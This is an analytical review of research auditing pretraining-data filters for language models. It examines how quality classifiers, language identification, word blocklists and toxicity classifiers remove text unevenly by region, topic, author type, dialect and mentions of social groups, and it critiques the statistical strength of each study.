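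The filter scored most of these articles lower than professional news. A profile of a student about to graduate, which advised younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work, received one of the lowest scores, 0.001. A report on Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99. To find out which features affected the scores, the team ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, which estimates how the score changes with one feature while the others stay the same. On a scale of 0 to 100, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points, and each doubling of its length raised it by 9.

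A second regression used the average scores of the 968 schools that the team could match to official records, along with census figures for each school's postal district or county.

| Trait | Coefficient | Meaning in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | 6.9 lower if everyone is rural than if no one is |
| Share of adults with a degree | 0.059 | 5.9 higher if all have one than if none do |
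| Typical home value | 0.010 | 1 higher for each doubling |
| Number of students | 0.006 | 0.6 higher for each doubling |
| Public, not private | 0.015 | 1.5 higher |

A school's student-teacher ratio made no significant difference, and neither did whether it was a charter or magnet school.

Each effect is small. A school's average score rises by one point for every 14-percentage-point increase in the urban share, or every 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. But these advantages tend to occur together. One school might have 250 students and be in a wholly rural county, where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. Another might have 2,000 students and be in a wholly urban county, where 65% have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. The regression predicts that the second school's average score will be about 15 points higher. Seven of those points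 come from the difference in urban share, three from degrees, three from home values and two from school size.

GPT-3's filtering rule turns such gaps into larger differences in the chance that an article is kept. An article that scores 0.20 has a 0.5% chance, and one that scores 0.35 has about twice that, 1.1%. Around these scores, an increase of 0.01 raises the chance by about 5% in relative terms. These figures are only a rough guide for a whole newspaper, because articles from the same school vary widely in score.

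The traits in the regression explain 14% of the variation between schools (an R² of 0.14), so a school's surroundings are a poor predictor of its score. The regression also has no measure of topic, so rural students may score lower because they write more about school events and less about national politics, rather than because of their style. The filter removes their articles either way, but the cause matters to anyone who wants to correct the filter.

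The rural effect is also hard to separate from politics. When the team added each county's 2016 Republican vote share, the rural coefficient shrank from −0.069 to −0.021 and was no longer significant, and the effect of home values disappeared. The effects of education and school size remained. Vote share had a coefficient of −0.114, so school newspapers scored about 1.1 points lower in a county with 10 points more Republican votes. Gururangan and colleagues left vote share out of their main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to influence students' writing. That judgment is reasonable, but the data fit either explanation. The result also doesn't mean that the filter removes conservative opinions, since nobody recorded what the articles argued.

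Adding the racial make-up of each school changed little. Schools with more Asian students scored higher, while the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect.

The sample leaves out schools without a website and schools rich enough to build their own, and teachers may have edited some of the articles. Postal district data describe the neighborhood and may not match the student who wrote the article.

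### Comparing the scores with other standards of quality

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three other standards because a developer could defend the filter by arguing that articles from richer and more urban places are simply better.

"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" (Gururangan et al., 2022) tested whether a replica of GPT-3's quality filter favors accurate news. The filter scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93 out of 1.

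They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Essays with better grades scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12), but the subject mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. The travel essays tend to describe personal experiences, which the filter appears to score lower.

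Finally, they scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction, novels, and even fan fiction.

As Gururangan and colleagues say, these standards are not neutral either. All the texts were real prose, so these comparisons don't test how well the filter serves its main purpose, which was to separate such prose from the spam and menus that fill a crawl. They do weaken the developer's reply. Among readable texts, the score mostly reflects subject and formality, so a low average for rural schools is little evidence that their students write worse.

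### Ten million websites that describe their owners

Lucy and colleagues looked at a much broader range of text than school newspapers from one country. Their dataset, AboutMe, covers 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl snapshots between 2020 and 2023. They took facts about each website's owner from its "about" page and used the filters to score another page from the same site, chosen at random.

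They extracted four kinds of fact by program:

- For topic, they counted the words on each "about" page, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and had a program sort the pages into 50 groups of similar size. These groups have no correct answer to check against.
- To tell individuals from organizations, they used the web address where it was clear, as with "about-us". Elsewhere a classifier looked at pronouns and personal names. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. About three-quarters of the websites belong to organizations.
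- For occupations and other roles, they labeled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to find phrases such as "I am a designer and mother". On held-out sentences, 86% of the words it marked were roles, and it found 94.5% of the real ones.
- For country, a program found place names and matched them to a geographic database, and each website took the country it mentioned most. This gave a country for 63% of websites. Using country endings such as ".uk" would have given one for only 10%.

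The country labels are sometimes wrong. In a check of 200 "about" pages, the program had identified the country correctly on 91%, but only 79% of the websites with a country came from the one they mentioned most, since a company may, for example, name the places it ships to. These errors probably blur the differences between regions more than they create them.

Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the paired pages. Four were classifiers like GPT-3's with different reference corpora. A fifth scored pages by how predictable they were to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, and a sixth was a set of rules from Gopher, an earlier language model. The other four were language identification programs. Developers use very different cut-offs, so the team tested most filters both by keeping only the top 10% of pages and by removing only the bottom 10%. A filter unbiased between groups would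 keep 10% of every group in the first case and remove 10% of every group in the second.

### Topics and occupations

Each classifier favored the topics of its reference corpus.

| Good examples | Kept most often in the top tenth | Removed most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | News (27%), film and writing (24% each) | Homes (21%), real estate and cleaning (18% each) |
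| Reddit-linked pages only | News (32%), software and writing (20% each) | Real estate (20%), homes (18%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News (28%), clubs, music and film (23% each) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewelry (20%) |
| Wikipedia only | Research (26%), film (25%) | Cleaning (22%), homes (20%) |

The reference corpus only partly explains how a filter ranks topics. The classifier and the predictability score were both trained on Wikipedia, but they ranked the 50 topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38. The predictability score's ranking was much closer to that of a language identification program, with a correlation of 0.86.

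The filter's strictness matters even more. Removing the bottom tenth of pages with a GPT-3-type classifier barely changed the mix of topics. The most affected topic, homes, fell only from 1.7% of pages to 1.5%. Keeping only the top tenth raised news from 1.4% to 3.8%. Many current filters, such as FineWeb-Edu's, are closer to keeping only the top tenth.

The results by occupation followed the results by topic. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages put 43% of game developers' pages and 34% of software engineers' pages in its top tenth, and 31% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. The classifier trained on Wikipedia put 31% of composers' pages in its top tenth, and about 20% of the pages by people who called themselves "momma", "mama" or "mommy" in its bottom tenth.

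Lucy and colleagues then compared each occupation's average score with its prestige in an American survey. All five model-based quality filters gave higher scores to more prestigious occupations, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary was significantly associated with scores from only two filters, the Gopher rules and the predictability score. These results don't fit well with the idea that filters simply favor high-status people. A filter that favors news, for example, will score reporters highly regardless of their prestige.

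For each occupation, the team compared all the pages by people in it with those that used more of its typical vocabulary. The more specialized pages scored higher in occupations that a filter already favored, but about the same or lower in the least favored ones. For example, a filter may be less likely to keep a home inspector's page if it describes inspecting homes in detail than if it is about something else.

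The Gopher rules don't use a reference corpus, but they also removed some topics far more than others. They removed 47% of pages in a topic about fashion and women and 19% in one about law. The most common reason was that a page had too few words. Online shops and the websites of jewelry designers and illustrators rely on pictures, so a minimum word count removes them regardless of what their text is about.

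### Language identification and English pages from Asia

The clearest regional difference in removal came from programs meant only to recognize English. CLD2, a language identification program from Google, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. All of these pages had already passed a fastText check for English with a cut-off of 0.5.

Part of the difference comes from topic. About 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belong to a topic about manufacturing equipment, which most filters score low. Lucy and colleagues therefore ran regressions that compared pages with the same topic, length and type of owner. Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identification programs. With fastText, an Asian page scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below a similar British one. This gap is modest on average, but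 a cut-off that removes the lowest-scoring pages can still remove many more from one group than from another.

Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that the programs had labeled as not English and found two causes. Sometimes the programs mislabeled English text because it contained names of people, products or places. In other cases the page used more than one language, because the writer switched between them or included a translation. Most pipelines give each page a single score. Suppose a community website in Malaysia posts a complaint about a bus route in English with a Malay translation below it, and fastText gives the page 0.6 for English. *CuraWeb*'s cut-off of 0.5 would keep the page, but FineWeb's cut-off of 0.65 would drop all of it, including the English text.

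The figure of 2.4 comes from a CLD2 cut-off of 0.99, which removed 5.2% of pages. The team had to set it that high because CLD2 gives most pages nearly the same high score. The Pile also used CLD2, but its cut-off of 0.5 would have removed fewer pages. The fastText results are closer to current practice, because the lowest-scoring tenth of pages fell below 0.68, almost the same as FineWeb's cut-off. The study may also understate the true loss, since pages that scored below 0.5 on the first check never entered the dataset.

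According to *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024), Common Crawl uses CLD2 to label the main language of each page, and about 45% of pages are labeled English. Developers who select pages by that label still inherit CLD2's mistakes.

Better programs exist for some languages, but many still assume one language per text. *AfroScope* (2026), a project on identifying African languages, lists this assumption as a limitation, because one label cannot properly represent mixed-language pages, pidgins and creoles. *MixLID* (2026) instead labels each token. Its developers trained it partly on sentences in which they had replaced words with loanwords. With token labels, a developer could keep the English half of the Malaysian page.

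The quality classifiers did not similarly favor pages from English-speaking countries. Among pages with the same topic, length and type of owner, the GPT-3-style classifier scored American pages slightly lower than African and Asian ones, by about 0.06 standard deviations. For English pages, language identification seems to cause most of the loss that depends on region itself, and the quality classifiers affect regions mainly through topic. The results for school newspapers are consistent with this because they compared places within the United States and did not hold topic constant.

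### Individuals, companies and national income

Lucy and colleagues found that filters favored individuals' pages over organizations' pages. They had expected the reverse, because organizations can pay for editors and individuals may write more casually. When a GPT-3-style classifier was set to keep the highest-scoring tenth of pages, it kept 15% of individuals' pages and 8% of organizations', which raised individuals' share from 25% to 37%. The Gopher rules removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organizations'.

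All the filters tend to reject online shops and product catalogs, most of which are run by organizations. But individuals' pages also scored higher than organizations' pages within most topics, except with the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. Organizations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and more of their "words" contained no letters. These results favor individuals as a group, but their scores vary. The GPT-3-style classifier put 16% of pages from the blog topic in its top tenth and another 16% in its bottom tenth.

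No filter showed a significant correlation between a country's score and its gross domestic product when China was excluded, although the team had also expected filters to favor richer countries. With China included, three filters showed a weak correlation, because China has a very large economy and very low scores.

This is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because the team used total GDP rather than GDP per person, which ranks India far above Norway. A country's English pages may also come from an unrepresentative part of its population. Travel is the most common topic among websites linked to Northern Africa, at 9%, and many of those pages are probably for foreign visitors. A filter could keep all of these pages and still leave out most of what people in Egypt or Morocco write.

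### From these audits to current corpora

Both studies estimate how much a filter changes each group of authors' share of the corpus, but not how far the groups' opinions differ. If support for some policy were 20 points higher among individuals than among organizations, and the kept pages were typical of each group, the rise in individuals' share from 25% to 37% would raise support in the corpus by 2.4 points.

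The studies also tested each filter alone, whereas a real pipeline uses many in a row. If two filters each remove 10% of a group's pages, the total loss could be anywhere from 10%, if they remove the same pages, to 20%, if they remove different ones. AboutMe covers only people and organizations with a website and an "about" page, so it leaves out people who post only on forums. Neither team trained a language model on the filtered text. Lucy and colleagues also point out that some people would rather not have their writing used for training, so removing a page does not always harm its author.

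Most of the filters in these studies are now several years old, and no published study seems to have repeated either test on the newer classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. The older results suggest that FineWeb-Edu's preference for educational subjects should favor teachers and historians over people who run hotels or sell houses, but that remains a prediction. Recent audits have mostly measured other things. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests 16 filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, but compares dialects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) count which groups the removed texts mention, regardless of who wrote them.

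The closest work to a regional audit of a current corpus is *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), which labels web pages by region. It used web addresses to assign regions to 25.6% of the 30.9 billion pages in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb-2. It also found that pages in the same language covered clearly different mixes of topics in different regions, for example in India and the United States, although its automated topic labels often disagreed with human ones. If that finding holds, adding American pages to a corpus would not make up for losing Indian ones.

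Their labels describe pages that survived FineWeb's filters, so they cannot show what those filters removed. But researchers could look up which labeled pages FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept and calculate a retention rate for each region. The results would be rough, because even among the highest-confidence labels, only 41% matched the region stated on the page, where one was stated. The largest group is British English, with 1.33 billion pages, presumably because British addresses often end in ".uk" while most American ones end in ".com", which doesn't indicate a country.

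## Audits of dialects and of mentions of social groups

Developers use word blocklists and toxicity classifiers to remove pornography, hate speech and abuse, however well written. Both select pages by their words, and some words common in abuse are also common in rap lyrics, sexual health advice and gay people's writing about their own lives. Several audits have therefore measured how often these filters remove text that is written in particular dialects or mentions particular social groups.

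### The C4 blocklist

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, is an early audit of C4. C4's blocklist, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Its makers wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words as people typed.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and found that the list had removed 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8% of the pages but held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens each, while the remaining pages averaged about 430. A single listed word was enough to remove a page, so longer pages were more likely to be removed.

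A program sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and baby care.

The team then searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each set they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the term and removal:

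PMI = log [share of pages with the term that were also removed / (share with the term × share removed)]

All shares here are of the corpus before the blocklist was applied. The result is zero if a term is unrelated to removal, and positive if the blocklist removes pages with the term more often than other pages. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for race and ethnicity. The team also read a sample of 50 removed pages. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, compared with 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample is too small for precise figures, but it suggests that most of these pages were the sort the list was meant to catch and that a sizable minority were not.

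Finally, the team had a program estimate the dialect of each page.

| Most likely dialect | Share removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

By these figures, the list was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in white-aligned English. The reliability of that ratio depends on how well the program recognizes the dialect.

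### How the dialect detector works and where it fails

African American English, which some linguists call African American Language, has its own consistent grammar. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes it as rule-governed and regionally diverse. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "he running", and use "be" for habits, as in "he be driving". Many, but not all, African Americans use it, as do some other people.

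The detector dates from 2016 and was trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. *Vernacular?* (2024) outlines the method. The detector's developers matched tweets to census figures for the places they came from, then averaged those figures across the tweets containing each word. A word common in tweets from mostly Black neighborhoods becomes evidence of African American English. A statistical model refines these associations and gives any text four scores, one each for African American, Hispanic, Asian and white English. Auditors usually assign a page to the dialect with the highest score.

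In *Data Caricatures*, Nicholas Deas and colleagues checked the detector against people. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4, with and without the blocklist, that the detector had labeled as African American English. They agreed well about which texts really had features of the dialect. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

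The agreement score is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.75 for a yes-or-no judgment, and the detector did much worse.

| Detector's probability of African American English | Pages in C4 | Share that speakers judged to have features of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
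| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of pages, only about two in five of the detector's African American English labels were right, and they were right less often when the detector was more confident. Deas and colleagues suspect that it reacts to single words, such as abbreviations and the names of rappers. A list of rappers' names and a software file full of # signs both scored 0.80. The check also left out most of the 280,604 pages in C4 that the detector had labeled. Nearly four-fifths of the labeled pages scored below 0.5, which means African American English was only the most likely of four options.

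Even a good detector produces many false labels when the dialect is rare. Suppose 1,000 pages in a million are in the dialect, and a detector finds 900 of them but also labels 0.12% of the other pages as dialect. It will produce about 1,200 false labels, so only 43% of the pages it labels as dialect will be in the dialect.

Because of these errors, the removal rate for genuine pages could be higher or lower than 42%. If two in five labeled pages were genuine, the blocklist could have removed 75% of the genuine pages and 20% of the mislabeled ones, or about 23% of the genuine pages and 55% of the mislabeled ones. The two programs may also react to the same words. For example, a reclaimed slur could both raise a page's dialect score and get the page removed.

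Deas and colleagues also used a second program, which provides a partly separate check by looking for 17 grammatical constructions, such as double negatives. All 17 were less common among the labeled pages after the blocklist was applied than before. The most common, omitting "is" or "are", became far rarer. The list must therefore have removed labeled pages with dialect grammar at a higher rate than labeled pages without it, which suggests that the true removal rate for the dialect was above 42%. The list may also have removed some speakers' writing at a higher rate than others', because the constructions people use vary with region and class.

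### How much dialect the corpora contain

Deas and colleagues ran the same detector on a dozen open corpora, sampling from the largest ones. The share of pages labeled as African American English ranged from 0.007% in the first RedPajama corpus to 0.18% in the second, which had little filtering. FineWeb-Edu fell below this range, at 0.0009%, but they treated it as a special case because it selects educational text.

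They compare these figures with an estimate that about 10% of Americans speak the dialect. The comparison is weak because much of the English web comes from other countries, and people who speak a dialect at home may write a business page or a news report in standard English. Nobody seems to know what share of unfiltered web pages is in the dialect.

In C4, the blocklist lowered the share of pages labeled as African American English from 0.11% to 0.08%, so the dialect was already very rare before filtering. The educational filter used to select FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb had a much larger effect, reducing the share from about 0.03% to around a thirtieth of that. A page labeled as African American English was therefore about 30 times less likely than the average page to pass the filter. Many of the labeled pages are probably song lyrics or lists of artists, which an educational filter would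 reject in any dialect, so the gap for ordinary writing could be much smaller.

Because the dialect is rare, losing some of it barely changes the overall mix of opinions. If 80% of dialect pages and 40% of other pages supported a policy, the drop in the dialect's share caused by the blocklist would lower support across C4 by about 0.01 percentage points. The loss could matter more when a model continues a text in the dialect, if the surviving dialect pages express different opinions from the removed ones. None of these audits recorded opinions, so they cannot show whether this is the case.

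### Lyrics, imitations and stereotypes

Much of the dialect that remains in these corpora is unlike everyday speech. Deas and colleagues looked for runs of eight tokens, about the length of a short phrase, that also appear in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They found such runs in nearly 15% of the labeled pages in C4 without the blocklist and in 12% with it. Short runs can match by coincidence, but the true figure could be higher because the lyrics collection is incomplete and the method misses altered spellings.

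The three speakers also thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be by a person at all. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and advertisements in which companies imitated it. One passage that the detector had labeled was in Hawaiian Creole.

When a text seemed to be written by a human and in the dialect, the speakers also rated whether it reinforced a stereotype and whether it would be appropriate for a language model to write.

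| | C4 with the blocklist | C4 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate for a model to write | 28.9% | 48.1% |
| Reinforces a stereotype | 24.5% | 40.7% |

This evidence suggests that the blocklist partly worked, since the dialect text it left was less often offensive. But the speakers hardly agreed. On the 41 texts they all rated, kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes, the latter no better than chance. Deas and colleagues had left both terms undefined because they wanted personal reactions. The estimate that a quarter of the dialect text in C4 is stereotyped is therefore an average of three people's differing opinions, and another three might give a very different figure.

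These findings suggest that adding more African American English to a corpus could give a model a worse picture of the people who speak it, if the added text consisted of parodies and marketing. Speakers may also want a model to understand the dialect without writing in it. *Data Caricatures* cites research in which African American users preferred and trusted chatbots that wrote mainstream English.

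### Quality filters and dialect

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters, including classifiers for language, toxicity and quality and several that use a large language model's ratings. They took 235,490 pages from the second RedPajama corpus that the detector had rated at least 0.8 likely to be African American English, and an equal number that it had rated at least 0.8 likely to be white-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the first group lower average scores. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text.

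This result covers newer filters than most audits, including those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, but it is less reliable than it looks. In C4, only about 30% of the pages that scored at least 0.8 had features of the dialect. If RedPajama is similar, most pages in the first group were mislabeled, and the test partly compared ordinary prose with lists of songs and artists. That could explain the odd result for Wikipedia, which has many such lists. The pages in the first group were also about a third shorter, and the test compared average scores rather than removal rates.

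Their second test used texts of known origin: 11,787 passages from recorded conversations, 10,000 song lyrics, and 50,000 tweets that the detector's developers had classed as African American. Eleven of the filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test had no matching texts in mainstream English, so it cannot show whether the filters favor one dialect over another. It suggests, though, that the filters do not especially penalize natural speech. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because few transcripts of such speech are online.

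### Text by a group and text about it

A dialect is at least a clue to who wrote a page. Other audits count mentions of a group, whoever wrote them.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pages that mention a minority, members of the minority wrote 40 and other people wrote 60, of which 30 are abusive. Two filters each remove 30 pages. One removes 25 abusive pages and 5 by members. The other removes 5 abusive pages and 25 by members, because those 25 use a reclaimed slur or discuss sexual health.

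| | Mentions left | Share by members | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 40% | 30% |
| First filter | 70 | 50% | 7% |
| Second filter | 70 | 21% | 36% |

An audit of mentions would show the same 30% loss for both filters, although the first made the corpus better for the minority and the second made it worse. An auditor would have to read what each filter removed to tell them apart.

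### Mentions of women and of people from former colonies

In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (March 2026), Marco Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora to learn how developers remove harmful text. They found less information about this in recent reports than in earlier ones. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several others mention no filter for harmful text in pretraining, and many of the rest describe their method too vaguely for others to reproduce it. Developers had shifted their attention to making models safe in post-training. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out the team behind Dolma, an open corpus, as an exception because it had checked its toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

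Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. A program found about 128,000 mentions of people in each sample and matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

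| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| The Pile's profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
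| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The harm filters mostly removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, but these rates were low. C4's word list lowered women's share of the mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality classifier based on Reddit-linked pages raised it from 21.5% to 24.7%, a change about ten times as large. The study's general conclusion that harm filters make vulnerable groups less visible holds for women, but it is doubtful for people of post-colonial origin, because C4's word list removed a smaller share of their mentions than of mentions of Western people of the same gender.

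Part of the difference between men and women comes from pornography. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. If the purpose is to keep pornography out of the corpus, this result is a success, though the filters also remove any serious writing about those women that uses a listed word.

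The evidence that the filters reduce harm is weaker, because the study had no independent measure of harm. It counted a sentence as harmful if one of the filters flagged it, and the filters often disagreed. The Pile's classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. The phrase "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the list of slurs. Quality filters are no substitute for harm filters, since the classifier based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

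The study also includes only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so pages by or about ordinary women have no effect on the results.

### Transgender and Central American mentions

Stranisci and colleagues followed this in June 2026 with an audit that covered words for groups as well as names. They applied four filters to single sentences from about 103,000 Common Crawl pages. The filters were C4's word list, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

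| Share of sentences flagged | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Central American mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

C4's word list also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. The audit concludes that all the systems flag marginalized groups too often, but among the pretraining filters only this word list did so for transgender people. Hatebase flagged them less often than cisgender people, since its slurs target other groups, and the remaining two hardly differed. (Three programs that screen a finished model's inputs and outputs also flagged transgender mentions more often.)

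These rates are far higher than the 1.6% to 4.2% that the same word list removed in the March study, probably because the audit calculated them only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, they do not measure the share of all writing about transgender people that the list would remove, and they may not show that the list treats the two groups differently. Suppose a word list flags 30 sentences in 1,000 about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 30 more about the first group but only 10 more about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is 30 in 60, or 50%, for the first group and 30 in 40, or 75%, for the second. This gap is close to the one in the audit, although the list treated both groups alike.

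Even this reading does not quite fit the published figures. If every sentence in the set had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. Until the team clarifies which sentences it counted, the comparison of 76.8% with 48.5% is weak evidence of how much text about transgender people a pipeline would lose.

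The 99.3% rate for Central American mentions is even stranger. The appendix doesn't explain it or give the number of sentences, though there must be at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them. A word list can flag nearly every sentence about a region only if nearly every one contains a listed word, which is not true of ordinary writing about Mexico or Guatemala. One possible cause is that a few sex advertisements appeared many times with small changes. The audit's margins of error for these rates treat each sentence as independent, so repeated text would make the result look much more certain than it is. Without examples of the sentences, the figure is weak evidence of how filters treat writing on Central America.

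### What the annotators would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. Their reasons included practical information (cited for 76 sentences) and a political viewpoint (cited for 54). Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence that explained how doctors examine warts.

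The students agreed on 85% of the 500 sentences, but kappa was only 0.46. The formula for kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because both kept most sentences. If they removed sentences equally often, each marked about 17% for removal, and both marked the same 9% or so. The share to keep would then be 91% if removal needed both votes and 76% if it needed only one. Some of the disagreements were about values. The students marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the advertisements treated women as goods, and kept others because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

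The team also chose the 500 sentences to include more of those on which the automatic systems disagreed, which are likely to be the borderline cases. Sentences that every system flagged would probably include more plain abuse, so the share worth keeping among all flagged text could be well below 88.5%. The students judged single sentences, whereas a filter like C4's removes the whole page. The team acknowledges that two annotators cannot represent the range of views on what is harmful. Still, the result shows that the filters flag a good deal of text that a careful reader would leave in.

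### The case for harm filters and the reply

A developer could point out that most of the removed pages that Dodge and colleagues read were offensive or sexual, and that a group gains nothing when a model learns from abuse of its members. Word lists also take little compute, and anyone can inspect them. The toxicity classifiers in the March study removed less than 1% of mentions of any group, which seems a small loss if they keep out the worst text.

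Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora, because a word's offensiveness depends on who uses it and how. A blocklist removes a reclaimed slur between friends and a legislative debate on same-sex marriage, but lets through an insult that uses only polite words. Under this view, a filter can still remove abuse but should recognize it by its meaning. Current filters often cannot do this.

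A classifier that scores the whole text might do better, though it can reproduce the prejudices of the people who labeled its training examples. The toxicity classifiers that Deas and colleagues tested were among the filters that gave lower scores to pages labeled as African American English, as earlier research on hate speech detection would predict. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes training a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removing the 5% of pages in each language rated most toxic. Because this quota applies to each language as a whole, a small group could still lose all its pages. If a dialect made up 0.1% of a language's pages and the classifier overrated its toxicity, the filter could remove every page in that dialect and use only a fiftieth of its quota.

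## Tests that change the style of a text and keep its meaning

Most audits of filters compare different documents. For example, the two sets of pages that *Data Caricatures* scored differed in length and probably in subject, as well as in dialect. In a paired test, researchers prepare two versions of each text with the same content, score both, and subtract one score from the other. Because subject and source are the same within a pair, any difference in score must come from form, meaning the wording, grammar and layout.

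It is hard to change a text's style without changing its content. The careful and casual bus posts in the worked example for GPT-3's filter differ slightly in content as well as style. In the careful post, residents walk two miles to the clinic, while in the casual one, the writer and the writer's mother do.

### Rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran a paired test on FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, name, date and place, add nothing new, change only style and formatting, and stay within 10% of the original length. The classifiers then scored both versions of each page on the usual scale from 0 to 5.

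| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that rose from 2 or less to pass a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The study's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but its results section gives 6%.)

The average rise is modest, but 6% of pages is a lot for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Rewriting every page this way would lead the filter to keep very roughly two-thirds more text, assuming the pages that already pass would still pass.

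Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subjects and tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each. The rewritten pages had higher average scores than the originals in all 26 subjects.

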